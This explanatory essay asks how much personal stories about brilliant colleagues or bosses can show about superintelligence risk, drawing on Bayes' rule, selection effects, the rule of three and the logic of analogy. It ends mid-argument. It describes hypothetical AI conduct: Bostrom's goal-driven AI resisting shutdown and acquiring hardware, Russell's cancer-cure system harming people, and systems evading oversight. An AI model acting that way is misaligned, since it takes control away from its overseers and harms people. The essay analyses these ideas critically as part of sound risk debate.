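# Anecdotes from personal experience as evidence in arguments about AI risk

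## What these arguments claim and how they are built

People who argue about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity often reason from people they have known, such as a brilliant colleague who had no wish to run anything, a boss who was less clever than everyone on staff, or a school bully with top marks. They tell these stories both to reassure and to alarm.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave a clear example while taking press questions at CES, an electronics trade show in Las Vegas, in January 2025. A reporter asked whether robots would stand with humans or against them. "With humans, because we're going to build them that way," Huang replied, according to the transcript in GamesBeat's *In the future, we will all manage our own AI agents* (2025). He then brought up superintelligence, which the reporter had not mentioned, and said the idea was nothing unusual.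 He said that he was of average intelligence, that he considered many people at Nvidia superintelligent in their fields, and that he preferred to be surrounded by such people. He predicted that everyone would have superintelligent AI to write software, plan supply chains or help with a podcast.

That reply contains two separate reasons for calm. Whether engineers will build robots to side with people is a question about engineering, and Huang's staff have no bearing on it. The remark about the staff is an argument from acquaintance, and Huang left most of it unspoken. Written out, it has four steps:

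1. Observation: Huang works among people who far surpass him at their jobs, and he is glad of it.
2. Generalization: very able people are, as a rule, safe and useful company for less able people.
3. Transfer: what holds for very able people would also hold for very able AI.
4. Conclusion: superintelligent AI is no great danger.

A listener can accept any of these and still reject the next. The observation is probably accurate, since Huang knows how he gets on with his own staff. The generalization is shakier, because by Huang's account Nvidia had more than a million résumés on its website and about 32,000 employees, so the people he meets at work are highly selected. Even if the generalization held for everyone who ever lived, the transfer to AI could fail. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked readers to picture a space of all possible minds, in which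 human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill look like opposites to other humans, but they are close neighbours in that space because their brains are nearly identical. An AI might be far from the human cluster. Even if the transfer were sound, the conclusion might not follow, because one dangerous system among many friendly ones could be enough for a disaster.

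Alarming anecdotes follow the same pattern. Someone who suffered under a clever bully and expects a clever machine to bully everyone has also generalized from one case and applied the result to AI. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to show how people wrongly apply human traits to nonhumans. Old science fiction covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given a human desire to a creature with no human ancestry. Expecting an AI to crave domination because ambitious men do would repeat the mistake, unless there is some further reason for an AI to want power.

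### Superintelligence and AI risk

In this debate, superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Huang used the word much more loosely, for employees who surpass him, though not necessarily every other human, in their own specialities. A superb chip designer may be an ordinary negotiator and a poor judge of character. Nobody has worked with a superintelligence in the strict sense, so every argument based on knowing very capable people has to extrapolate from differences between people to a difference that may be far larger.

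AI risk here means the risk that AI systems themselves cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, treats loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review links such scenarios to systems that could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. AI risk in this sense excludes job losses and crimes that people commit using AI. Huang ended his answer at CES with "It's humans that are harmful. Machines are machines," which is a remark about misuse. Someone could agree that misuse is serious and still dispute whether machines will always be only tools.

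Opinions on AI risk in this sense differ widely. *IABIED Book Review* quotes a September 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). He has also called AI safety "paramount", so his confidence doesn't mean he thinks precautions are pointless.

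In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for worry, sets it out in six premises taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to make agents with acceptable goals than to make agents with bad goals that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

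Stories about acquaintances might be evidence about whether great ability tends to come with decent goals, whether able agents seek power, and whether those who seek it succeed. They are not evidence about other parts of this chain, such as what computers will cost in 2070. The word "some" in the fourth premise also makes it hard to rebut with reassuring stories. Even if nine in ten brilliant people have no interest in power, some brilliant people may still seek it, and the same would go for AI systems.

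### The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which does not include wisdom or goodness. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. If aliens offered a person a million dollars for every paperclip they made, the person would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without the payment, and without having to want something nobler.

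The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes in the same paper that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also allows that some pairings of intelligence and goal may be impossible, since a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's version is more explicit that the thesis requires only at least one possible agent for a given pairing, and need not hold for every design or every way of building AI. So the thesis does not imply that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the systems that companies build. A training method might well produce systems whose goals improve or get worse as their abilities grow, and either result would be consistent with the thesis.

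Both sides lose sight of the difference between a claim about possible minds and a forecast about AI. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for defending the modest claim about possible minds, then arguing as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated and that a good outcome is therefore very unlikely. The criticism is fair when people do this, because showing that something is possible doesn't show how likely it is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects scenarios of AI with dangerous goals of its own as highly unrealistic, arguing that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that in evolved creatures, learning depends on what the organism needs to survive and flourish. That may be right about animals, but it counts against a forecast about AI only to the extent that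 training ties abilities to values in a similar way, and it hardly affects the claim about possible minds.

A single story about a cruel genius is enough to show that human brilliance does not guarantee kindness, though it does not show how often brilliant people are unkind. Stories about kind geniuses, however many, would not refute the orthogonality thesis.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that power, resources and survival help with most goals, so agents with very different goals may seek them. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It does not hate anyone or want to rule, but it has a reason to acquire hardware, which would let it calculate more decimals, and to prevent anyone from switching it off, which would stop the calculation. Bostrom adds that such an agent would also find it useful to improve itself, develop better technology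 and protect its present goals. Instrumental convergence is thus a further reason to expect AI to seek power, which the bug-eyed monster example lacked. It does not depend on human ambition, so a colleague's lack of ambition does not answer it directly.

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's formulation combines the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent is therefore likely to pursue them. Agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the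 leading arguments fail to establish this. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more mixed conclusion through formal analysis. He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, since without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always rank its options by how much power they bring. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This exception is a problem for arguments from everyday life, because hardly anyone knows a person who has had such a chance.

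### Anecdotes and other kinds of support

An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases from someone's own experience, not gathered by any sampling method. In a survey, someone chooses the respondents by a method and counts their answers, so it can estimate how common something is. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says everyone should get an AI tutor* (Burleigh, 2025) includes both. The anecdote comes from Huang, who told the journalist Cleo Abram that thousands of people around him did their work far better than he could, and that this had never made him feel "no longer necessary". Burleigh contrasts this with a 2023 Harris Poll in which about 40% of US workers who knew ChatGPT worried that it would take over their jobs. Neither the story nor the poll is evidence about human extinction. The poll covers many more people, but it measures worry, which can be mistaken even when it is widespread.

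A thought experiment doesn't need to describe a real event. Thorstad quotes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials. The case is meant to show what a badly stated goal might permit, so asking how often this happens would be a mistake. Real names can make a thought experiment look like a report of something that happened. An example on Arbital has Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, to explain why an agent would resist changes to its own goals. The example would work equally well if the historical Gandhi had been less gentle.

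An illustration makes a claim easier to grasp without adding support for it. Thorstad's bank example illustrates how something can be useful to an agent that still declines to pursue it, and an invented person would have served as well. The story becomes evidence if someone argues that Thorstad would not rob the bank, that most people are like him, and that AI systems will probably be like people. That argument depends on whether Thorstad is typical and whether what is true of people carries over to AI systems. Thorstad comes close to making it a few lines later, when he remarks that very few people seek global power and that most normal humans find the prospect of world domination unappealing. Huang's example of his employees has also served both purposes. At CES it mainly helped convey what living with superintelligence might be like, and in the interview with Abram it supported a prediction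 about work.

Some anecdotes are about AI itself. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would follow the plan in Russell's story, and it refused and gave moral reasons. An argument based on this anecdote doesn't have to generalise from people to AI, but it still has to generalise from one conversation to the behaviour of other systems, and from what a model writes about an imagined situation to what a far more capable model would do in a real one.

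Expert testimony is a judgment offered for acceptance because the speaker knows the subject. Huang's "0% chance" is testimony, and how much weight it deserves depends on his knowledge of AI and on his interests. Hong observes that AI development at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, though stronger defences against rogue AI agents would too. Testimony and anecdote are harder to tell apart when an expert tells a story, because listeners may trust the story on the strength of the expert's authority. Huang's expertise in chip design, for example, does not make his staff more representative of people in general.

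### The main arguments

Five arguments of this kind recur, four of them reassuring.

- Clever people do not seek power: the most brilliant people someone knows would rather do research than rule, so a superintelligence would have no wish to rule either.
- Cleverer people are kinder: intelligence and understanding seem to make people more decent, so a mind far beyond ours should be more decent still.
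- Bosses manage cleverer staff: Huang and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both point to people cleverer than themselves who work for them without trouble, and expect AI to fit the same arrangement.
- Intelligence brings little power: the cleverest people seldom run anything, and even the ablest humans achieve nothing very impressive, as one entry in the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* has it, so extra intelligence would not let an AI take over.
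- Experience of people gives cause for alarm: able people have often deceived, exploited or crushed those weaker than themselves, so humans should expect no better from an AI that is abler than they are.

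## How much a personal anecdote can show

All five arguments generalize from people someone has met. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, or the claim that it always brings cruelty, but it doesn't show how common cruel or gentle geniuses are.

One brilliant tyrant is enough to refute the claim that brilliant people never seek power, but few people defend such an absolute claim once they have thought about it. They usually mean something looser, such as "very able people are decent as a rule", which one case can neither establish nor refute. Someone who holds that brilliant people rarely seek power can treat the tyrant as an exception, but then has to show how rare the exceptions are, and that takes a count of people chosen by some known method. Anyone who says that clever people usually trample on others needs the same kind of count.

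The story also has to be accurate. Employers see how their engineers treat them, but may know little about how the engineers treat their juniors or their families.

### Weighing a story with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

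odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation is relevant evidence only if it can help distinguish whether the claim is true or false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003).

*Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* works through a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3, so the odds of disease rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. A positive result from a test that came out positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would raise the probability by the same amount, because the change depends only on the ratio.

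Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, and then reflects that all their clever colleagues are kind. The effect on that probability depends on how likely kind colleagues are if the claim is true, compared with if it is false. People who expect danger mostly do so for reasons such as instrumental convergence, or the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intended. Neither reason implies that human chip designers will be unpleasant. Kind colleagues are therefore almost equally likely either way, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 20%.

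The ratio may be somewhat lower. If kind colleagues are 0.8 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds of danger fall from 0.25 to 0.20, and the probability from 20% to about 17%. The ratio could be 0.8 if part of the worry rested on the idea that intelligence makes any mind cruel, since kind colleagues are evidence against that idea. The table splits the 20% accordingly, using invented figures.

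| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of having kind colleagues | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, because intelligence makes minds cruel | 5% | 18% | 1.0% |
| Dangerous for other reasons | 15% | 90% | 15.6% |
| Not dangerous | 80% | 90% | 83.3% |

The observation nearly eliminates the first possibility and makes the second slightly more probable. More stories about kind colleagues would add very little, because even an unlimited number could only eliminate the first possibility completely, leaving the probability of danger at 15/95, or about 15.8%. Lowering it further would require evidence about the other reasons.

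The same arithmetic applies to alarming stories. If a cruel and brilliant boss is 1.25 times as likely in a world where superintelligence would be dangerous as in one where it wouldn't, an estimate of 20% rises to about 24%. People who start with very different estimates can also agree on how strongly a story counts as evidence. If two people both give the story about colleagues a ratio of 0.8, one would move from 90% to about 88% and the other from 1% to about 0.8%. They would still disagree about the danger because their initial estimates were so different.

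### Selection effects

A person's colleagues have already passed several filters. Employers turn away applicants with bad references. Some dangerous people are in prison, and the law deters others. People known for treachery lose jobs, and most people drift away from those who treat them badly. A selection effect is the distortion that comes from drawing conclusions about a whole population from cases filtered in ways like these.

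The distortion can be large even when the filters are imperfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 brilliant applicants are ruthless, and an employer rejects 90 of them along with 180 of the other 900. The firm ends up with 10 ruthless employees among 730, or about 1.4%, compared with 10% of the applicants. An employee who judged brilliant people by these colleagues would underestimate how common ruthlessness is by a factor of about seven, without misremembering or exaggerating anything. Nvidia has far more applicants than jobs, so it has had plenty of opportunity to filter. Filtering also weakens correlations among the people who remain, a problem known as range restriction, which matters for claims about intelligence and power.

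Observations of colleagues can still be useful evidence. Huang's experience of Nvidia's engineers would be excellent evidence about whether those engineers are pleasant to be around, because he has met them. It is weaker evidence about able people in general.

Alarming stories are also a selected sample. A fraud investigator meets clever people mostly after they have cheated someone. Biographers prefer conquerors to able people who lived quietly, and an adult may remember one clever bully from school and forget the thirty clever classmates who bothered nobody. Often someone else then chooses which stories reach the audience. Timmerman Report's *Scientists love data and data reveal most people prefer anecdotes* (2021) describes how Republican Voters Against Trump, a campaign group in the 2020 US election, invited disaffected Republicans to upload videos telling their stories, then selected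 and promoted the best. Each video may have been sincere, but nobody could estimate from the published set how many Republicans felt that way.

Some cases never become anecdotes. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report having had no burglary with one where only 10% report anything. An absence of reported burglaries is much better evidence in the first city, though even there it depends on residents answering truthfully. Victims of betrayal may also not know that it happened, in which case they will count the colleague who deceived them as honest.

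### What a clean record shows

Someone may have worked with 200 clever people, none of whom ever betrayed a trust. Even if we set the filters aside and treat the 200 as a representative sample, that record is compatible with a fair amount of treachery among clever people.

Let p be the probability that any one colleague commits a betrayal, and assume that the colleagues are independent of one another. The probability that one colleague does not is 1 − p, so the probability of a clean record with all 200 is (1 − p)^200. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that probability at 5%:

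(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

So the clean record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. For n cases, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

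The surgeon Eypasch took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), applied it to colleagues' reports of perfect safety records for keyhole surgery. In the published series he chose, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on a single series of this kind.

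The 1.5% is an upper limit and a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later calculations because it seems cautious can backfire. Formulas meant to assume nothing beforehand don't give a single best guess either. Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/202, or about 0.5%, for the next colleague, while another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The paper recommends putting all the available information into the starting estimate, which for colleagues might include what is known about fraud at similar firms.

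How much a clean record shows also depends on how closely anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that a report of no harmful events should prompt questions about how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients there were and how long the researchers followed them. It matters just as much how many of the colleagues ever had the chance to betray someone. If only 10 of the 200 could ever have gained much from a betrayal, the record covers 10 real trials, and the exact formula gives a limit of about 26%. Most people's experience includes no trials in which someone had the chance to seize lasting power over others.

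#### Why the rate matters differently for copies of one AI

Institutions can tolerate a 1.5% rate of betrayal among people. In a million people, about 15,000 would betray a trust, mostly for unrelated reasons and at different times, and the other 985,000 could notice and respond.

A company can run one AI model as millions of copies, and the copies share the same flaws because they are the same program. Suppose that 1.5% of models, rather than 1.5% of individuals, have a serious hidden flaw. Among a million copies of one model, the expected number of flawed copies is 15,000, the same as among a million individuals, but there is a 98.5% chance that none are flawed and a 1.5% chance that all are. If all are flawed, there is no unflawed copy to report the problem honestly.

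Copies of a model would not necessarily all misbehave at once, because they receive different instructions and work in different settings, and a flaw may appear only in some of them. Shared design also has an advantage, since a developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and may be able to correct them together. But a million conversations in which a model behaved well are good evidence only about that model in similar conversations. They are closer to a single case when estimating how often companies build flawed models, and the rule of three assumes independent cases, so they shouldn't be counted as a million cases for that estimate.

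### Why stories persuade

*When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an early experiment on the influence of anecdotes, in which Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett gave undergraduates information about courses they might take. Recommendations from a few other students influenced their choices, but average ratings from hundreds of students did not, even though the ratings were much better evidence. One explanation is that people expect even a tiny sample to resemble the population it comes from, a tendency Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called belief in the "law of small numbers".

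Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, tested the effect of a story that added no new information. Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whom the injections had not helped. Jamie had no side effects and was already counted in the trial's failure rate, so the story should not have changed anyone's view of the treatment. Yet among the 431 people in the first experiment's final sample, those who read it rated the treatment as less effective and were less willing to try it or give it to a child. Adding a success story did not reliably undo this effect. In a larger experiment with 1,539 people, the researchers showed a diagram of 100 patients with Jamie's figure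 circled. The diagram improved people's use of the statistic, but Jamie's story still lowered their opinion of the treatment by about as much as it did without the diagram.

A success story placed beside the statistic had no detectable effect, so bad news seems to have more influence than good news. That would help people who tell alarming stories about clever bosses more than people who tell reassuring ones. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because readers who had just seen a success rate of 87.3% already expected Jamie to get better.

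A story can sway people even when they know it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to estimate what share of analysts had rated a hypothetical company positively, starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. In the key cases, they then learned that the verdict was about a different company. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the correct response was to return to 50%. Their estimates stayed 1.3 percentage points off in the direction of the verdict when they had seen it alone, and 4.2 points off when it came with a story. The gap was also about three points in a version where participants knew before reading that the information was irrelevant. With more neutral stories, the extra effect was smaller and could not be distinguished from zero.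 Roughly a third of the average effect appeared among people who said that the story had not influenced them.

Four points on a scale of 100 is a small shift, and the paragraphs were dull and described fictional companies. Still, the result suggests that calling a story about a brilliant colleague "only an anecdote" may not remove all of its influence, even on listeners who accept the disclaimer.

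People also remember stories longer than statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by only 32%. In an article for the Japanese research institute RIETI, the same researchers warn that people can form lasting misperceptions when the stories they remember are unrepresentative.

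How easily examples come to mind can also affect people's judgments. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 142 papers on experiments in which people listed either a few or many examples of something and then made a judgment. People based their judgments partly on how easy the listing had felt. The average effect was medium-sized, although publication bias had inflated it. So a person who quickly thinks of two kind geniuses may feel surer that geniuses are kind than a person who struggles to think of ten.

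Stories do not always persuade people better than statistics do. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that narratives had an overall advantage, but the evidence was mixed where researchers had compared them with statistics. Line and colleagues themselves cite work by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss as evidence that people can use statistics properly outside medicine. In Hoeken's *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, 324 people read a newspaper article claiming that a new cultural centre would make a profit, and statistics persuaded them more than a single example did.

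The mixed results seem to depend partly on how much the audience has at stake. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affects the reader personally, and less persuasive when it was low. *UTA study* (Booth, 2020) summarizes the finding as a tendency to rely on anecdotes when anxious and vulnerable. Human extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, so anecdotes may work especially well on people who take AI risk seriously and less well on those who find it remote.

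A 2015 meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives increased both people's sense of risk and their intention to act.

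In three later experiments, Hoeken and Lettica Hustinx separated two ways of using a case. Statistics were more persuasive than an anecdote when the argument generalized from one case to a whole class. An anecdote was as persuasive as statistics when the argument drew an analogy between two similar cases, but it was less persuasive when the cases were dissimilar. The readers were being fairly sensible, since "My brilliant staff are harmless, so brilliant people are harmless" is a generalization and needs statistics. "My brilliant staff are harmless, so a brilliant AI would be" looks like an analogy, which can make a single case seem sufficient, but its strength depends on how similar the staff and the AI are.

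### What anecdotes are good for

Sometimes anecdotes are the only data there are. This has long been true in medicine, because trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect of a drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that some side effects appear only in reports that arrive after a drug has gone on sale. Despite their worries about Jamie, Line and colleagues give an example in which anecdotes were right. After the Covid-19 vaccines came out, people began reporting changes in their menstrual cycles, and later research confirmed the effect.

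A detailed story can also suggest a cause, which a bare percentage cannot. Suppose that a gifted chemist turns down the job of running her department because it would leave no time for chemistry. Her case suggests that some able people avoid power because it would keep them from something they want more, though it does not show how many scientists feel the same. One could test this explanation by asking whether scientists accept such posts more often when they can keep their laboratories. Similarly, a story about a clever bully might suggest that the trouble came from a lack of supervision rather than from cleverness, and one could test that by comparing workplaces that supervise people closely with those that do not.

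Drug regulators handle such reports sensibly. They take them seriously as signs that something may be wrong, but according to the same drug safety guide, official guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Nobody knows how many patients had the same reaction and didn't report it, or how many took the drug without trouble. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials, the guidance is to apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied.

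## When a comparison with people can be carried over to AI

A regulator who knows how often patients suffer a side effect can apply that rate to the next patient, who is another human being taking the same drug. Someone who knew exactly how often brilliant people betray a trust could likewise apply that rate to the next brilliant person. To apply it to a superintelligence, they would also need a reason to think the rate carries over from people to AI, and better sampling of people doesn't provide one.

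### The reference class problem

A reference class is a group of cases used to judge a new case by how often something happens in the group. Insurers, for example, price a young driver's policy by the accident record of young drivers. But every driver belongs to many groups, such as 22-year-olds, nurses and owners of small cars, and each group has its own accident rate. The reference class problem is that the rates alone do not show which of a case's many classes to use.

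The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with invented figures, in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, so whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go depends on whether he is judged as an Englishman or as a patient.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with tuberculosis. He thought that if nobody has counted how they fare in Madeira, no formula can work it out from the two broader figures, and the only option is to collect the missing information.

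Philosophers usually treated this as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it also arise when probability is treated as a degree of belief or a physical tendency. He proposed treating every probability as conditional. Madeira then has one probability of helping Smith given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two do not conflict. Hájek conceded that Smith still has to decide which to act on.

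A future AI is in Smith's position, with more classes to choose from and fewer figures. The table shows five of them.

| The AI as | What usually happens in that class | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A hired expert | Most experts do the work and leave when the employer dismisses them | Little danger, so long as ordinary management works |
| A child | Most children absorb much of their parents' outlook, then outgrow their control | Safety depends on the upbringing |
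| A rival species | The abler species often displaces the weaker one | Grave danger |
| Software | Programs do what their code specifies, mistakes included, until someone fixes them | Faults and misuse, but no takeover |
| A new technology | Early accidents lead to safer designs and regulation | Harm that people learn to limit |

These descriptions could all be true of the same AI. It could do an expert's job, get its outlook from the people who trained it, run as software and compete with humans for resources.

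No program or other technology has ever wiped out humanity, but that record is not decisive. Even if 100 technologies have changed the world without causing extinction, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the extinction rate per technology. Anyone looking back would also find a clean record whatever the true rate, because a technology that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

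Reichenbach's advice doesn't help much here, because widening the class adds data but makes the data less relevant. The narrowest class, superintelligences, has no members. Existing AI systems form a wider class with plenty of members, but none of them are superintelligent. The class of all intelligent agents is wider still, but nearly all its members are animals and people.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for AI, including an animal, a slave, an alien, a weapon, humanity's "mind children" and the new electricity. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal in court. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs described the models as sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, which would make copyright infringement likely. Others answered that the models store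 no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which might be lawful. Someone who uses a comparison to forecast what an AI will do can be mistaken. Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, which is a reasonable view of metaphors that frame a law but not of comparisons used for forecasting.

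### What makes an argument by analogy good

People usually compare AI with one or two familiar things rather than surveying a whole class of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of such arguments. Two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has a further feature, and so the second probably has it too. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the new thing the target. In Huang's remark about his staff, the source is Nvidia's engineers and the target is a superintelligence. The known likeness is that both surpass Huang at their work, and the further feature is being good to have around.

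John Stuart Mill held that every likeness makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the likeness is irrelevant. Irrelevant likenesses are easy to find. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. For example, in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

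An analogy can be weaker even when the things compared are more alike. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But early Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold hinders life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogy needs a causal link, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the further feature being inferred. John Norton's *Analogy* (2011) quotes her example of whether the presence of humans on the earth is a reason to expect them on the moon. Hesse answered that this depends on whether the properties the two share help to cause human life, and whether properties peculiar to the moon would prevent it. The earth and the moon are both round and orbit the sun, but roundness does not sustain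 human life, and the moon has no air.

Hesse also required the target to have every essential feature of the source. Physicists once understood heat by analogy with a fluid, since it flows from hot places to cold ones. But a fluid is conserved as it flows, and physicists later found that heat is not, because it can turn into work. Heat therefore lacked a feature on which much of the theory of fluids depended.

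The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he conjectured that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting this property with the other twelve, but they had always occurred together, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source, which may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. He also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

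Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane may resemble a lift more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the resemblance did not matter because the reason for liability was missing.

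The weak point in Huang's argument is that surpassing one's employer is probably not what makes an engineer good company. If the engineer is good company because of fellow feeling or a wish to keep a good job, the argument needs a separate reason to think that a superintelligence would have that feeling or wish. The story of the clever bully has the same gap, since nothing in it suggests that cleverness made the bully cruel.

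Norton goes further than Hesse and Bartha. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the target. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and joined the lit part, as sunlit patches on mountain peaks do on earth at sunrise, and he concluded that the moon has mountains. Norton observes that the earth was only a convenient comparison. Galileo could equally have mentioned a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face. His conclusion depended on the fact that the moving dark patches on the moon were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight.

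Norton also doubts that general warnings against false analogies help much, because people usually recognize a false analogy only when they already understand the subject. Sound travels through air, and water waves travel through water, so nineteenth-century physicists reasonably supposed that light waves needed a medium too. They had to learn more about light before they could see the mistake.

Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal scheme for reasoning by analogy. But in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bartha objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance where the underlying fact is unclear. That fact is certainly unclear for superintelligence, but Norton's approach is still useful there because it directs attention to how the AI works rather than how closely it resembles a colleague.

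### How little a single group can show

Simple statistics show why having known many people helps so little in judging an AI. Suppose we can measure a trait, such as reluctance to harm others, on a numerical scale. Humans are one kind of mind, each separately designed AI is another, and each kind has its own average. These averages vary around an overall average with standard deviation τ, and individuals vary around their own kind's average with standard deviation σ.

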